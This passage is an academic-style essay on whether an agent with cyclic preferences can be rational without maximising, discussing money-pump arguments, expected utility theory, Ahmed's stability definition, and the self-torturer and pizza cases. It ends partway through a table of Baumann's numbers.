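# Can an agent be rational without maximising? Instrumental rationality, consequentialism and intransitive preferences

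## The question and the notions it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists read it as a theory of instrumental rationality, which is choosing well as a means to whatever one wants or values. On the standard version, a rational agent ranks its options from better to worse and chooses from the top of the ranking. But some preferences run in a circle. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no option ranks highest. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether an agent with such preferences must be irrational.

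### A professor and three contracts

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the standard theory, opens with a story set in 1955. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. The dean, who knows these preferences, takes a $20 bribe for each of three swaps, first A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The professor now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is suggesting C again.

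An earlier version comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, where the victim is a Mr. S. and the villain a cynical head of department. They granted that Mr. S. might have a good reason for each of his three comparisons. Their complaint was about the set. A rational choice, they held, selects an alternative to which the agent prefers none of the others. Whichever contract Mr. S. picks, he prefers another one, so his preferences make a rational choice impossible for him. The bribes come only afterwards in their paper. Gustafsson puts the weight on the bribes: the professor pays for something he could have kept for free, and the structure of his preferences led him to do it. Philosophers call a series of offers like the dean's a money pump. (Gustafsson concedes that this simple one fails against a professor who sees all the offers coming,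 and he builds others.)

Both arguments imply that the professor is irrational. Alternatively, he may be perfectly rational by his own standard of evaluation, meaning the attitudes or principles by which his choices count as serving him well or badly. He would then depart only from consequentialism, which here means the view that choice should depend on outcomes alone, not the ethical doctrine of the same name. Suppose he signs A and sends the dean away, leaving him with a good rank, a tolerable salary and his $60. He has turned down C, which he prefers to A in a straight comparison, so anyone who looks only at those two contracts will think he has made a mistake. He can answer that his choice also depended on something else, such as the presence of B on the desk or a resolution he made before he walked in.

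*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) comes closest to a worked-out defence of the professor. Thoma argues that instrumental rationality does not in general require agents to maximise or to have transitive preferences. It requires these only of agents who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across contexts. This would clear the professor of irrationality if he has no such desire. But it would not show that consequentialism is what he violates, and Thoma also thinks that falling for a money pump is often irrational.

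### Preferences that run in a circle

A preference is a comparative attitude: the agent ranks one option above another, all things considered. The usual definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets them out, start from weak preference. Write A ≿ B when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Then:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≿ B, and not B ≿ A.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: A ≿ B and B ≿ A.
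- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: for any three options, if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.

From here on, "preference" without an adjective means strict preference. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* defines a preference cycle as a finite sequence of options in which the agent strictly prefers each option to its predecessor and the first to the last. The professor's cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, is as short as a cycle can be. Two options cannot form a cycle, because B ≻ A requires B ≿ A, which A ≻ B rules out.

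Every cycle violates transitivity. The professor has A ≿ B and B ≿ C, so transitivity would require A ≿ C, but he has C ≻ A, which means that he does not have A ≿ C. However, preferences can be intransitive without containing a cycle. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with two cases. In both, a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two, indifferent between two and three, and prefers three to one. These preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle. If she also prefers less sugar whenever she cannot taste the difference, she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle.

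Completeness is a separate condition, which the professor satisfies because he can rank any two contracts. Someone violates it if they neither prefer one of two options, such as an apple and an orange, nor count them as equal. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by a small change to one option. If you are indifferent between the fruits, making the apple slightly worse should make you prefer the orange, whereas a preferential gap remains after at least some small worsening.

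Three choices are not enough to show that a person's preferences are cyclic. If the professor takes A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday, his preferences may be cyclic, or he may have changed his mind on Tuesday night. Davidson and colleagues noted that if a preference were only a particular act of choosing, we could never establish anyone's ranking of more than two alternatives, because each choice might come from a momentary ranking that is itself transitive. They preferred to treat preferences as dispositions that last for a while, with choices as evidence for them, and said they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if it turned out that he had changed his mind about A and C along the way. The dispute is about an agent who knowingly and steadily holds all three preferences at once.

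An agent maximises when she chooses an option to which she prefers no other available option. The professor can do this when choosing between any two of the contracts, but not when choosing among all three. The other irregular agents can always maximise. The person with the gap prefers neither fruit to the other, so choosing either one maximises. The drinker who cares only about taste can take two lumps or three. Any agent without cycles can maximise over a finite set of options. Suppose she starts at any option and moves to another whenever she prefers it to the one she is at. Without a cycle she never returns to an option she has left, so she eventually stops at one to which she prefers no other. This is why cycles, rather than intransitivity in general, are the hard case for anyone who wants to separate rationality from maximising.

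### Why no utility function fits

A utility function attaches a number u(X) to each option X, in such a way that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y. For the professor's preferences it would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

and no number is greater than itself.

The same two-line argument applies to longer cycles. More generally, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. The function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2, 300 does.

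A more complex formula can't represent the professor's preferences either. Suppose it adds a score for rank to a score for salary, with the salary score curving upwards or downwards. Any such formula still gives each contract a number of its own, so the two lines apply again. His preferences form a cycle because he weighs the *differences* between contracts. Relative to the steps in rank that go with them, a difference of $1,000 counts for more with him than two differences of $500 taken one after the other, and a number assigned to a single contract can't represent that.

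### What a representation theorem proves

Ordinal utilities don't help with risk, because averaging them makes no sense when 3 and 300 would have served equally well. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by letting agents have preferences over lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok gets 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). In general, the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam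 at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

This procedure takes for granted that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. The theorem removes the assumption and puts conditions on her preferences in its place. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. Write XpY for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. The remaining conditions, in the form Gustafsson uses, are these:

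- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for any Z and any probability p above zero. Mixing the same third thing into both sides does not change the preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. No prize is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability.

An agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as great an expected utility. So an agent who meets the axioms chooses *as if* she were calculating expected utilities, whether or not she actually calculates them. The utilities are derived from her preferences and summarise them. The figure of 3/4 for Bangkok records how the traveller feels about certain gambles, and she need not be pursuing some quantity of which Bangkok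 contains three quarters.

The theorem implies only that nobody can describe the professor as maximising expected utility. This by itself is not a criticism of him. It becomes one only if rational agents must satisfy the axioms, which no representation theorem proves. Schwarz says in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the theorem gives an argument for maximising expected utility only once someone has explained why rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. The explanation he finds attractive is that agents who violate them make plainly bad choices when they face a sequence of decisions. This explanation relies on money pump arguments, so whether it succeeds depends on the premises of those arguments.

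### Three claims that people run together

Much of the dispute over the professor comes from treating three claims as one:

1. A rational agent serves its ends.
2. A rational agent maximises.
3. A rational agent cares only about outcomes.

The claim about ends is the least controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines an agent as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. It distinguishes two things we might want from such an agent: that her attitudes and actions cohere with one another, and that she does what she has reason to do. Suppose she wants a gin and tonic, and mixes tonic with petrol that she believes is gin. Her intention coheres with what she wants and believes, but on some views she has no reason to mix that drink. The debate about the professor's case concerns coherence, not whether academic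 rank is really worth $500.

A definition could also settle the matter too early. Veit (2024) points out in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that economists often use "rational" to mean little more than consistent in choice. If consistency includes transitivity, the professor is irrational by definition. Veit concludes that there is no single true theory of rationality, and that whether to assume transitivity depends on the purpose of one's model. That seems right for models, but whether an agent with cyclic preferences defeats its own ends seems to have an answer that doesn't depend on how we define "rational".

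That rational agents maximise is a further claim, though it rarely gets a separate defence. Thoma quotes the philosopher Lara Buchak calling expected utility theory the "orthodox theory of instrumental rationality", and the phrase is typical. Davidson and colleagues thought it obvious that a rational agent chooses an option to which they prefer no other, but this is the claim that rational agents maximise. Their argument therefore shows that Mr. S. cannot maximise, but it shows that he is irrational only to readers who already accept that rational agents maximise.

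There may be ways to serve one's ends without maximising. On Thoma's view, the true standard lies in an agent's more basic desires, in this case for money and for standing. Preferences among whole contracts at best summarise those desires, so a choice that goes against the preferences need not frustrate the desires. Another possibility, which Thoma finds in the work of the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, is to judge whole courses of action. Andreou holds that an agent's series of choices should not leave her in a worse category of outcome than she could have reached. Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, proposes a test that also looks at sequences. If your choices permit a path to some outcome, that outcome should be among those you would have chosen directly from everything the sequence could lead to. A professor who would never directly choose "contract A, less $60" fails the test if he lets the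 dean lead him there. Neither proposal tells the agent to find a best option, but it is less clear whether an agent with cyclic preferences can satisfy them.

Neither the claim about outcomes nor the claim about maximising implies the other. A professor might rank whole histories instead of contracts, putting "A, without ever having dealt with the dean" above "C, by bribery", and then choose from the top of that ranking. He maximises, yet he cares about how he came by his contract, which is not an outcome unless one stretches the word. The professor in the story has three preferences that depend only on rank and salary, which are features of the contracts themselves, and he still cannot maximise. So calling him a non-consequentialist needs an argument just as much as calling him irrational does, because a cycle among outcomes does not on its face involve caring about anything else. The best-known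 attempt to show that it does, in a precise sense of "consequentialism", is a theorem of the economist Peter Hammond.

The dispute is about whether serving its ends requires an agent to maximise, and whether it requires the agent to care only about outcomes.

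## What an agent's choices are judged against

Anyone who says that the professor serves his ends badly needs a measure of how well he serves them. Philosophers have used at least four: whether he takes the means to what he intends, whether he satisfies his preferences among the options, whether he satisfies the attitudes behind those preferences, and whether someone could argue him out of his way of choosing. None of these requires transitive preferences without a further premise.

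### Taking the necessary means

The least demanding standard concerns intentions. Suppose the professor intends to become a full professor and believes that he will succeed only if he intends to sign contract A today, yet he has no intention of signing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely agree that such a person violates some requirement, which they usually call means-end coherence. The requirement applies only if the belief is about what he must *intend*. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she will have to use her instruments and cause pain. She needs to intend to use the instruments but not to cause the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain.

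There are two ways to formulate the requirement:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E, and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires you to intend M, or give up intending E, or give up the belief that links them.

The difference between the narrow-scope and wide-scope versions is clear when the means are immoral. Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope version, rationality requires him to intend the killing. On the wide-scope version, he can also comply by giving up his intention to stay in power. The wide-scope requirement therefore forbids a combination of attitudes. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, discusses an example of this kind from John Broome. Chris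 intends to buy a boat and believes that he must borrow money to buy it, so he cannot rationally keep both attitudes without intending to borrow.

One objection to the wide-scope version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* is that it treats the three ways out as equally good, although dropping a belief about means seems less rational than dropping the end. Another concerns a politician who can change neither his ambition nor his belief, so he can comply only by intending the murder. If he ought to comply, and ought to take any necessary means to what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder.

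Whether or not these objections succeed, neither version helps to show that the professor is irrational, because neither mentions preferences or constrains how he ranks the contracts. If he intends to sign A, and intends whatever he thinks he must do to get it signed, he is coherent, and the same would be true if he had settled on B or C. He can be coherent even while the dean keeps taking his money, because at each swap he intends to get the next contract, believes that he must pay $20 for it, and intends to pay. He would be incoherent if he also intended to keep all his money and believed that this required him to refuse the dean, but his three preferences do not commit him to that intention.

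Brunero doubts that coherent intentions are enough for instrumental rationality. Suppose Chris sees no reason to borrow money, still weakly intends to borrow it, and fails to notice that he therefore has no reason to buy the boat. His intentions are coherent, but he has reasoned badly about means and ends. A more common limitation is that we usually choose between several means, none of which is necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can fly or go by sea. To criticise her for taking an expensive flight, we have to know what else she wants and how much she wants it.

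### Preferences as the measure

Decision theorists usually judge an agent's choices against her preferences among the options themselves. In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) describes the resulting view that the point of instrumental rationality is to serve the agent's preferences well. This is straightforward with two options, because the agent should take the one she prefers.

It might seem that a standard made of preferences would at least require the preferences to be in good order. But if preferences are the measure, there is nothing further for them to get wrong. A critic has to show that the professor's cycle costs him something, and the obvious candidate is the $60 he pays the dean. He ends up with "A less $60" when he could have had A, which he prefers. The trouble is that a similar complaint applies whatever he does. If $60 is too small to change his other comparisons, the four outcomes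 form a larger cycle:

A ≻ A less $60 ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

The agent prefers some available alternative to each of A, B and C. So if "A less $60" is a bad result because he prefers another available option to it, then A, B and C are bad results too.

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma argues that the usual defence of decision theory switches between two standards for judging an agent's choices. Its first step, that agents should maximise, is plausible if the standard is the agent's preferences over options. Its second step, that the professor has lost something, relies instead on his more basic desire for money. Judged by desires like that one, he may not need to maximise.

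Thoma's later paper is more favourable to preferences as a standard. She points out that a critic can condemn "A less $60" using only the professor's preferences, if we look at the whole series of swaps and everything it could have led to. He prefers A to "A less $60", and A does just as well in comparison with B and with C. So there is no reason to end up with the poorer version, even though avoiding it means turning down a swap that he would accept if it were his only choice. The preference-based standard therefore has some force against the bribes, but none against the cycle, because A, B and C all remain acceptable.

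### What the preferences are meant to sum up

Thoma nevertheless thinks that preferences are not the final standard for judging choices, because a person can be mistaken about them by her own lights. She gives three reasons, and the first is about the order in which people deliberate. The professor starts with considerations for and against each contract, such as the standing of a full professor or the extra pay of an assistant, and works towards an overall ranking. He could go wrong along the way, for instance by giving the word "assistant" more weight than he thinks it deserves. Thoma calls his starting points partial attitudes, because each concerns an option only in some respect. When the ranking misrepresents them, she holds that the instrumental rationality of his choices should be judged against the partial attitudes.

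Her second reason is about options that are worse in one respect and better in none. Suppose an agent cares about money and sees no other difference between A and "A less $60", but somehow prefers the second. If preferences were the final standard, rationality would require the agent to take the worse deal. That is surely wrong, because the agent wants the money. This is the strongest of the three reasons, because defenders of the preference-based standard will also want to say that the agent has made a mistake, and they can't say so without appealing to something other than the preference, such as the desire for money.

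The third reason comes from economic policy. Libertarian paternalists try to steer people towards their own ends without taking away options. To identify those ends, economists "purify" people's actual preferences by treating some of them as errors. This makes sense only if a preference can be an error by the person's own standards. As Thoma says, the reason is weak, since the economists could be wrong.

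These reasons also count against Andreou's proposal to judge outcomes by categories such as "good" and "poor", because putting an option in a category still means judging it as a whole.

The professor has two partial attitudes that bear on whether his preferences must be transitive. By rank he puts A first, then B, then C, and by pay he puts them in the opposite order. Each ordering is transitive. In every pair of contracts, one is better in rank and the other in pay, so the principle that ruled out "A less $60" does not apply. The cycle comes from how he trades rank off against pay. He may decide on reflection that $1,000 does not make up for two steps in rank, in which case his preference for C over A was a mistake and the cycle disappears. If all three preferences survive reflection, his attitudes to rank and pay give no reason to single out one of them as the error. Thoma's own argument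 for transitivity relies on a further desire, for stable dispositions to choose, which the professor may not have.

### Choices that survive argument

Ahmed arrives at his test for sequences of choices by asking what could persuade the professor to change. In *Rational choice* he proposes that a theory of rationality should give irrational people a reason to choose differently that they can recognise as one. His test, which he calls the stability definition, counts a pattern of choice as rational if nobody could argue the agent out of it without bringing in new information.

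It applies to an agent's choice rule, which says what she would be willing to take from any set of available options, including options that lead to further choices. Let T be a decision tree, meaning a branching sequence of choices that ends in outcomes. Write T\* for the set of all outcomes in the tree, C(T\*) for those she would accept if she could pick directly from that set, and C\*(T) for those she might actually reach by following her rule through the tree. Her rule is rational if and only if, for every tree T,

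C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*).

In words, her choices never lead her to an outcome that she would have rejected at the outset.

In one of Ahmed's examples, a drinker offered any two quantities of wine takes the larger, but offered all the quantities at once, she wants exactly one glass. At a party, the host offers her a first glass and, if she accepts it, a second. If she declines the first she gets nothing, and if she accepts it she will go on to take the second. Only her own choices prevent her from having the one glass she wants. If she foresees this, she will welcome a host who offers to limit her to one. Her preferences between pairs are transitive, since she always prefers more wine to less, so transitivity is not enough for rationality in this sense.

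It isn't necessary either. Two versions of the professor share the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and differ only in what they would sign with all three contracts on the desk. Their choices match two of the rules that *Rational choice* compares:

| Contracts on offer | Easygoing professor signs | Single-minded professor signs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | C | C |
| A, B and C | A or B | only A |
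| Rational on the stability definition? | Yes, if he also picks sensibly between sets of contracts | No |

To see why they differ, suppose the dean puts A and C in the left drawer and B in the right. The professor has to open one drawer and sign a contract from it. The single-minded professor wants A but can't get it, because the right drawer contains only B, and if he opens the left he will sign C, which he prefers to A. The easygoing professor can open the right drawer and sign B, which he finds acceptable. The dean can't stop him from getting an acceptable contract by rearranging them. Some drawer must contain B, and once the professor opens it he will either sign B or pass it over for A, which he also finds acceptable. Ahmed proves that an agent in this position can also find an acceptable route through longer sequences.

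The same reasoning works for a professor who accepts any two of the contracts, or all three. Only a professor who insists on a single contract fails to be rational in Ahmed's sense, because he always prefers another contract to it, and the dean can put those two in the same drawer. So a cyclic agent can be rational in this sense if he accepts more than one option from the whole set.

Ahmed's case against the single-minded professor assumes that a choice rule takes only the still-available options as its input. Decision theorists call this assumption separability. A professor who is left with A and C must therefore choose C, regardless of what he turned down earlier or had resolved to do. A single-minded professor who opened the left drawer and signed A, because that was his plan, would get exactly what he wanted. The definition of a choice rule excludes him without showing that he is irrational.

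Ahmed contrasts his definition with a stronger condition that he takes from Hammond, on which the outcomes an agent may end up with depend only on which outcomes are possible, and not on the shape of the tree. In the notation above, this replaces the inclusion with an identity:

C\*(T) = C(T\*).

The easygoing professor is not a consequentialist in Hammond's sense, because what he ends up with depends on how the dean arranges the same three contracts. With A and C in the left drawer and B in the right, he ends up with B. If the dean moves B to the left drawer and C to the right, the professor opens the left drawer and signs A. Yet he is rational by one fairly careful standard, even though his preferences are cyclic.

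*Rational choice* uses an example to argue that violating the identity need not be a fault. A search committee would be happy with any of three candidates, but the human resources department makes it choose in two rounds, eliminating one candidate in each. In the first round the committee always eliminates the candidate who comes last in the alphabet, and then it picks at random between the other two. The eliminated candidate never gets the job, although the committee would have accepted him in a direct choice, so the committee violates the identity. It may have been unfair to him, but it wanted a suitable appointment and got one, and it is hard to see what argument, by its own standards, should make it change.

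This is a good reply to anyone who presents Hammond's condition as a requirement of serving one's ends. Ahmed goes further and says that his own definition expresses consequentialism better than Hammond's, since it lets other principles operate only among outcomes that are already acceptable. That claim is more contestable, because the alphabet does affect who gets the job, and on a strict reading, people who care only about outcomes would not let it.

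### Do the axioms tell people what to want?

Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, asked in what sense expected utility theory describes reason and found two very different answers in the literature. David Gauthier read the theory as putting into practice the idea that reason's only role is instrumental. The other view, which she traced to Leonard Savage, is that the theory gives a formal, non-instrumental account of how we reason.

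The objection to the instrumental reading is that the axioms constrain ends. A purely instrumental theory should take an agent's ends as given and criticise only the means. David Hume even said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. But transitivity applies to preferences among final outcomes. If the contracts are what the professor ultimately wants, a theory that forbids his three preferences forbids a pattern of ends. He may still value rank above money or money above rank, but he may not hold all three preferences together, and this looks like a norm about what to want.

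One reply is that coherence is part of having ends at all. On this view the axioms do not add a norm, because someone whose attitudes violated them would have no ends for reason to serve. *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes a version of this idea, which Wedgwood calls the interpretivist understanding of preference. Having a preference means that the best interpretation of your behaviour ascribes it to you, and the best interpretation makes your preferences obey the axioms as far as possible. Wedgwood objects that this shows at most that people behave *as if* they had such preferences. He thinks rationality is a property of real mental states.

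There are other reasons to doubt that the reply can save transitivity. The words "as far as possible" allow that some people's preferences are incoherent, and the professor is easy to interpret, since he can give a reason for each comparison. A stricter version, on which incoherent preferences are not preferences at all, would make his cycle impossible, and then nobody could call him irrational for having it. The reply is more plausible as a claim about extreme cases. If a person's choices showed no pattern, we might well doubt that he had any ends, but one cycle among three contracts is far from that. Some axioms are also too strong to be conditions on having ends. Wedgwood notes that the representation theorems require complete preferences over an infinite set of prospects, and finite creatures do not seem able to have infinitely many preferences.

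A better reply is that thinking about means can itself be a way of criticising ends. According to *Rational choice*, a set of ends is irrational if no choice of means could reliably serve it, and the single-minded professor is an example. If so, the fact that an axiom constrains ends does not show that it isn't instrumental. We have to check the axioms one at a time, and the results are unexpected. Ahmed argues that under uncertainty his definition supports something close to independence, the axiom about mixing the same third thing into two options. Suppose a coin toss will give you a fixed prize if it lands heads and a choice between tea and coffee if it lands tails. Choosing in advance, you would settle on tea if the heads prize were $10 and on coffee if it were nothing. But once the coin has landed tails you face the same choice in both cases. If you would then take tea, you defeat your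 advance choice of coffee, and if you would take coffee, you defeat your advance choice of tea. Transitivity, which most people find far more obvious, apparently gets no such support. Ahmed himself calls this odd. (The coin argument relies on separability again, because it assumes that your choice after tails cannot depend on what heads would have paid.)

Thoma's view suggests another answer to the objection. If the professor's ends are rank and money, then his preferences among contracts only summarise those ends, and an axiom about the preferences does not constrain the ends. This would rescue the instrumental reading of expected utility theory, but its defenders would still have to explain why intransitive preferences serve his ends badly.

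### Can any behaviour pass?

Calling an agent "rational by her own standard" may be uninformative, because some standard will fit any behaviour. The professor's $60 was well spent if we judge it by the standard of enriching deans. If he may choose his standard after the fact, none of his choices can count as irrational.

The most obvious safeguard is to require that the standard consist of attitudes the agent really has, whether or not she acts on them. The professor has no wish to enrich the dean, so that goal is not a standard for his choices. This is one reason to insist, as Wedgwood does, on real mental states. If we infer the standard from the agent's behaviour, the behaviour can hardly fall short of it.

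An agent also has to keep to the same standard from one choice to the next. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Suppose he does care about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday arrives, and he faces 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he gladly accepts 1.2 extra units on Tuesday to be rid of 1 on Wednesday, which leaves him with 6.2 and 4. On Tuesday, when both days matter to him equally, he has no objection to moving 1.1 units from Tuesday to Wednesday. He ends up with 5.1 units on each day instead of 5. *Rational choice* points out that the loss comes from combining the pattern of concern he has on Monday with the different one he has on Tuesday. A man who never cared about Tuesdays, even on Tuesdays, could not be exploited this way, and Ahmed accepts that he could be rational. Parfit thought it irrational to prefer the worse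 of two pains for no reason, but that is a criticism of the man's ends, which a theory of instrumental rationality does not have to endorse.

A standard based on real and steady attitudes may still be too lax, as Ahmed's definition shows. Suppose a third professor has the usual preferences between pairs, including a preference for A over "A less $60", but finds every outcome acceptable whenever there are more than two. If he takes the bribes, he ends up with "A less $60", which he would have accepted from the full set of four. His choice rule can pass the test, and Ahmed would let him dismiss the loss. Yet he seems to have wasted $60. Thoma's partial attitudes explain why, since he cares about money and now has the same contract with less of it. He can't escape the criticism by denying that he cares about money, because extra pay is his whole reason for preferring C to A.

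This verdict rests on the modest principle that an agent should not knowingly end up with an option that is worse than another available one in some respect she cares about and better in none. The principle doesn't require her to maximise or to have transitive preferences, but she can violate it, so a standard that includes it is not empty. It counts against the professor who pays the dean but not against one who signs A, B or C and keeps his $60.

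## Cyclic rankings that have reasons behind them

The professor can give a reason for each of his preferences, but his inventors wanted to show that something was wrong with him. Other philosophers have constructed cycles that they defend. Some of these cycles concern what a person prefers, while others concern which outcomes are better or which acts are permissible. An objection to cyclic preferences may not apply to the other kinds.

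### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. The dial runs in single steps from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or advance it by one setting, for which he gets $10,000. He may never turn it back, but at the start of each week he may try out any settings before the dial returns to its place, so he knows how they feel.

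Each step seems worth taking, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and he would gladly give up the whole $10 million he has earned by setting 1,000 to be back at 0. If each number stands for a setting together with the money earned on the way to it, his preferences are

1,000 ≻ 999 ≻ … ≻ 1 ≻ 0 ≻ 1,000.

The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle, but Quinn did not think that the values of the outcomes do, and even said that "better than" is transitive. He also thought that most of us are like the self-torturer in some way, since we like to eat but care about our appearance.

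Unlike the professor, the self-torturer never pays anyone, so it is less obvious what has gone wrong if he ends up at 1,000. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, considers it misleading to answer that 1,000 serves his preferences worse than 0, where he started. Wherever he stops, he prefers some other setting. If he stops at 30, for instance, he would rather be at 31. Quinn allows him to stop there, so Quinn cannot condemn 1,000 merely because the man prefers another setting to it. Duncan MacIntosh even argued that a man who really has these preferences should go all the way to 1,000, because at every earlier setting he does better by moving on.

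Andreou's solution is that we sort outcomes into categories such as "good", "okay" and "terrible", as well as having preferences among them. In her book *Choosing Well*, she defends a rule that relies on these categories and forbids ending a series of choices in a needlessly low one. Setting 30 with $300,000 may well be good, whereas setting 1,000 is terrible despite the money, so Andreou can condemn 1,000 without condemning 30.

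The rule has to apply to the whole series of choices. As Thoma explains, no single advance takes the self-torturer from a definitely good outcome to one that is definitely just okay. If one did, he would presumably prefer not to make it. The boundaries between the categories are vague, so a choice between neighbouring settings never looks like a choice between categories. He has to stop somewhere in the clearly good range, even though he would prefer to advance again, and the theory does not specify exactly where.

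The categories are less useful against the dean's bribes, because "A less $60" may be in the same category as A. Andreou has a separate principle for such cases, which is that an agent should not end up with an option that differs from another available one in a single respect and is worse in that respect. This is a narrower version of the principle that counts against paying the dean. It does not apply to the self-torturer, since every higher setting comes with more money. She therefore needs the categories to explain why he should stop, although Thoma thinks a choice rule stated purely in terms of preferences could exclude the most painful settings without them.

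### What an unnoticeable step costs

Another response is that the self-torturer has misjudged his own interests. Andreou (2024) says in *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality* that critics commonly look for mistakes that might lie behind a cycle and assume that the agent is making one of them, even if his preferences seem reasonable. Quinn worried that this strategy makes things too easy for theorists who like tidy preferences. Still, an obvious candidate for the mistake is assuming that a step he cannot feel does him no harm.

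Suppose we price the pain at each setting at the sum that would exactly compensate him for living with it instead of with no current. He would give up $10 million to get from 1,000 back to 0, so the price of 1,000 is more than $10 million. The price rises from zero to that figure in a thousand steps, so the average step adds more than $10,000. At least one step therefore adds more than the $10,000 he is paid for it, and he should refuse that step even though he cannot feel the difference.

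The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on each setting having its own number. If such numbers existed and his preferences followed them, his preferences would not be cyclic. So he can reply that the argument relies on a premise he denies. To answer him, a critic needs independent evidence that unnoticeable steps change how he feels.

His weekly experiments can provide some. Suppose he compares every setting with 1,000. He can tell 0 apart from 1,000, but he cannot tell 1,000 apart from itself. So there are two neighbouring settings where he can tell the lower one apart from 1,000 but not the higher one. In practice, his guesses would probably become slightly less reliable from one setting to the next. Either way, two settings that feel the same when he compares them directly can differ in a way that his sensations reveal.

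This undermines the idea that the steps do him no harm, but it doesn't show that the harm of any step outweighs the $10,000. That would follow only if the harms of the small steps added up to the harm of all the steps together. The self-torturer can admit that each step does him some harm and deny that the harms add up in this way.

Critics can also appeal to vagueness. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing all the grains one by one does. If the self-torturer reasons that setting n + 1 must be tolerable because setting n is, he makes the same kind of mistake. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, answers this charge for a similar case. A coffee drinker gets one cent for each grain of sugar in her cup. She cannot taste a single grain, so she always prefers one more grain and one more cent. But she finds a cup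 with 10,000 grains so disgusting that she would rather have one grain and one cent than 10,000 grains and $100. Baumann points out that she never infers that a cup is good from the previous one being good. She judges only that each cup is better than the one before, which could be true even if both were bad.

That seems right, but Baumann also accepts a principle that makes vagueness harder to dismiss. He holds that good options are better than neutral ones and neutral ones better than bad ones, so he allows cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. The self-torturer's cycle includes both good and bad settings. If each setting were definitely good, neutral or bad, some advance would take him from a good setting to a neutral or bad one, and he would have to prefer not to make it. His cycle can satisfy Baumann's principle only if there is no definite boundary between the good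 settings and the rest, as Andreou supposes. The coffee drinker has the same problem if the sweetest cup is bad and not just less good than the others.

### Differences that do not add up

In Baumann's main example, Fred sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. On the way he remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4, and since the extra $2 hardly matters to him, he prefers the spaghetti. Then he thinks of a restaurant that serves saltimbocca for $6. He likes it much more than spaghetti, and again the extra $2 hardly matters, so he prefers the saltimbocca. But when he compares the saltimbocca with the pizza, the $4 difference matters to him, and he prefers the pizza. Fred's preferences form a cycle, as the self-torturer's do, but Fred can notice the difference at each step.

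Baumann represents Fred's preferences by giving numbers to the differences between lunches instead of to the lunches. For each change from one lunch to another, he adds the gain in taste to the gain in money, counting losses as negative. Fred prefers the new lunch if the total is positive.

| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
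| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |
| Sum of the three changes | 0 | 0.797 | 0.797 |

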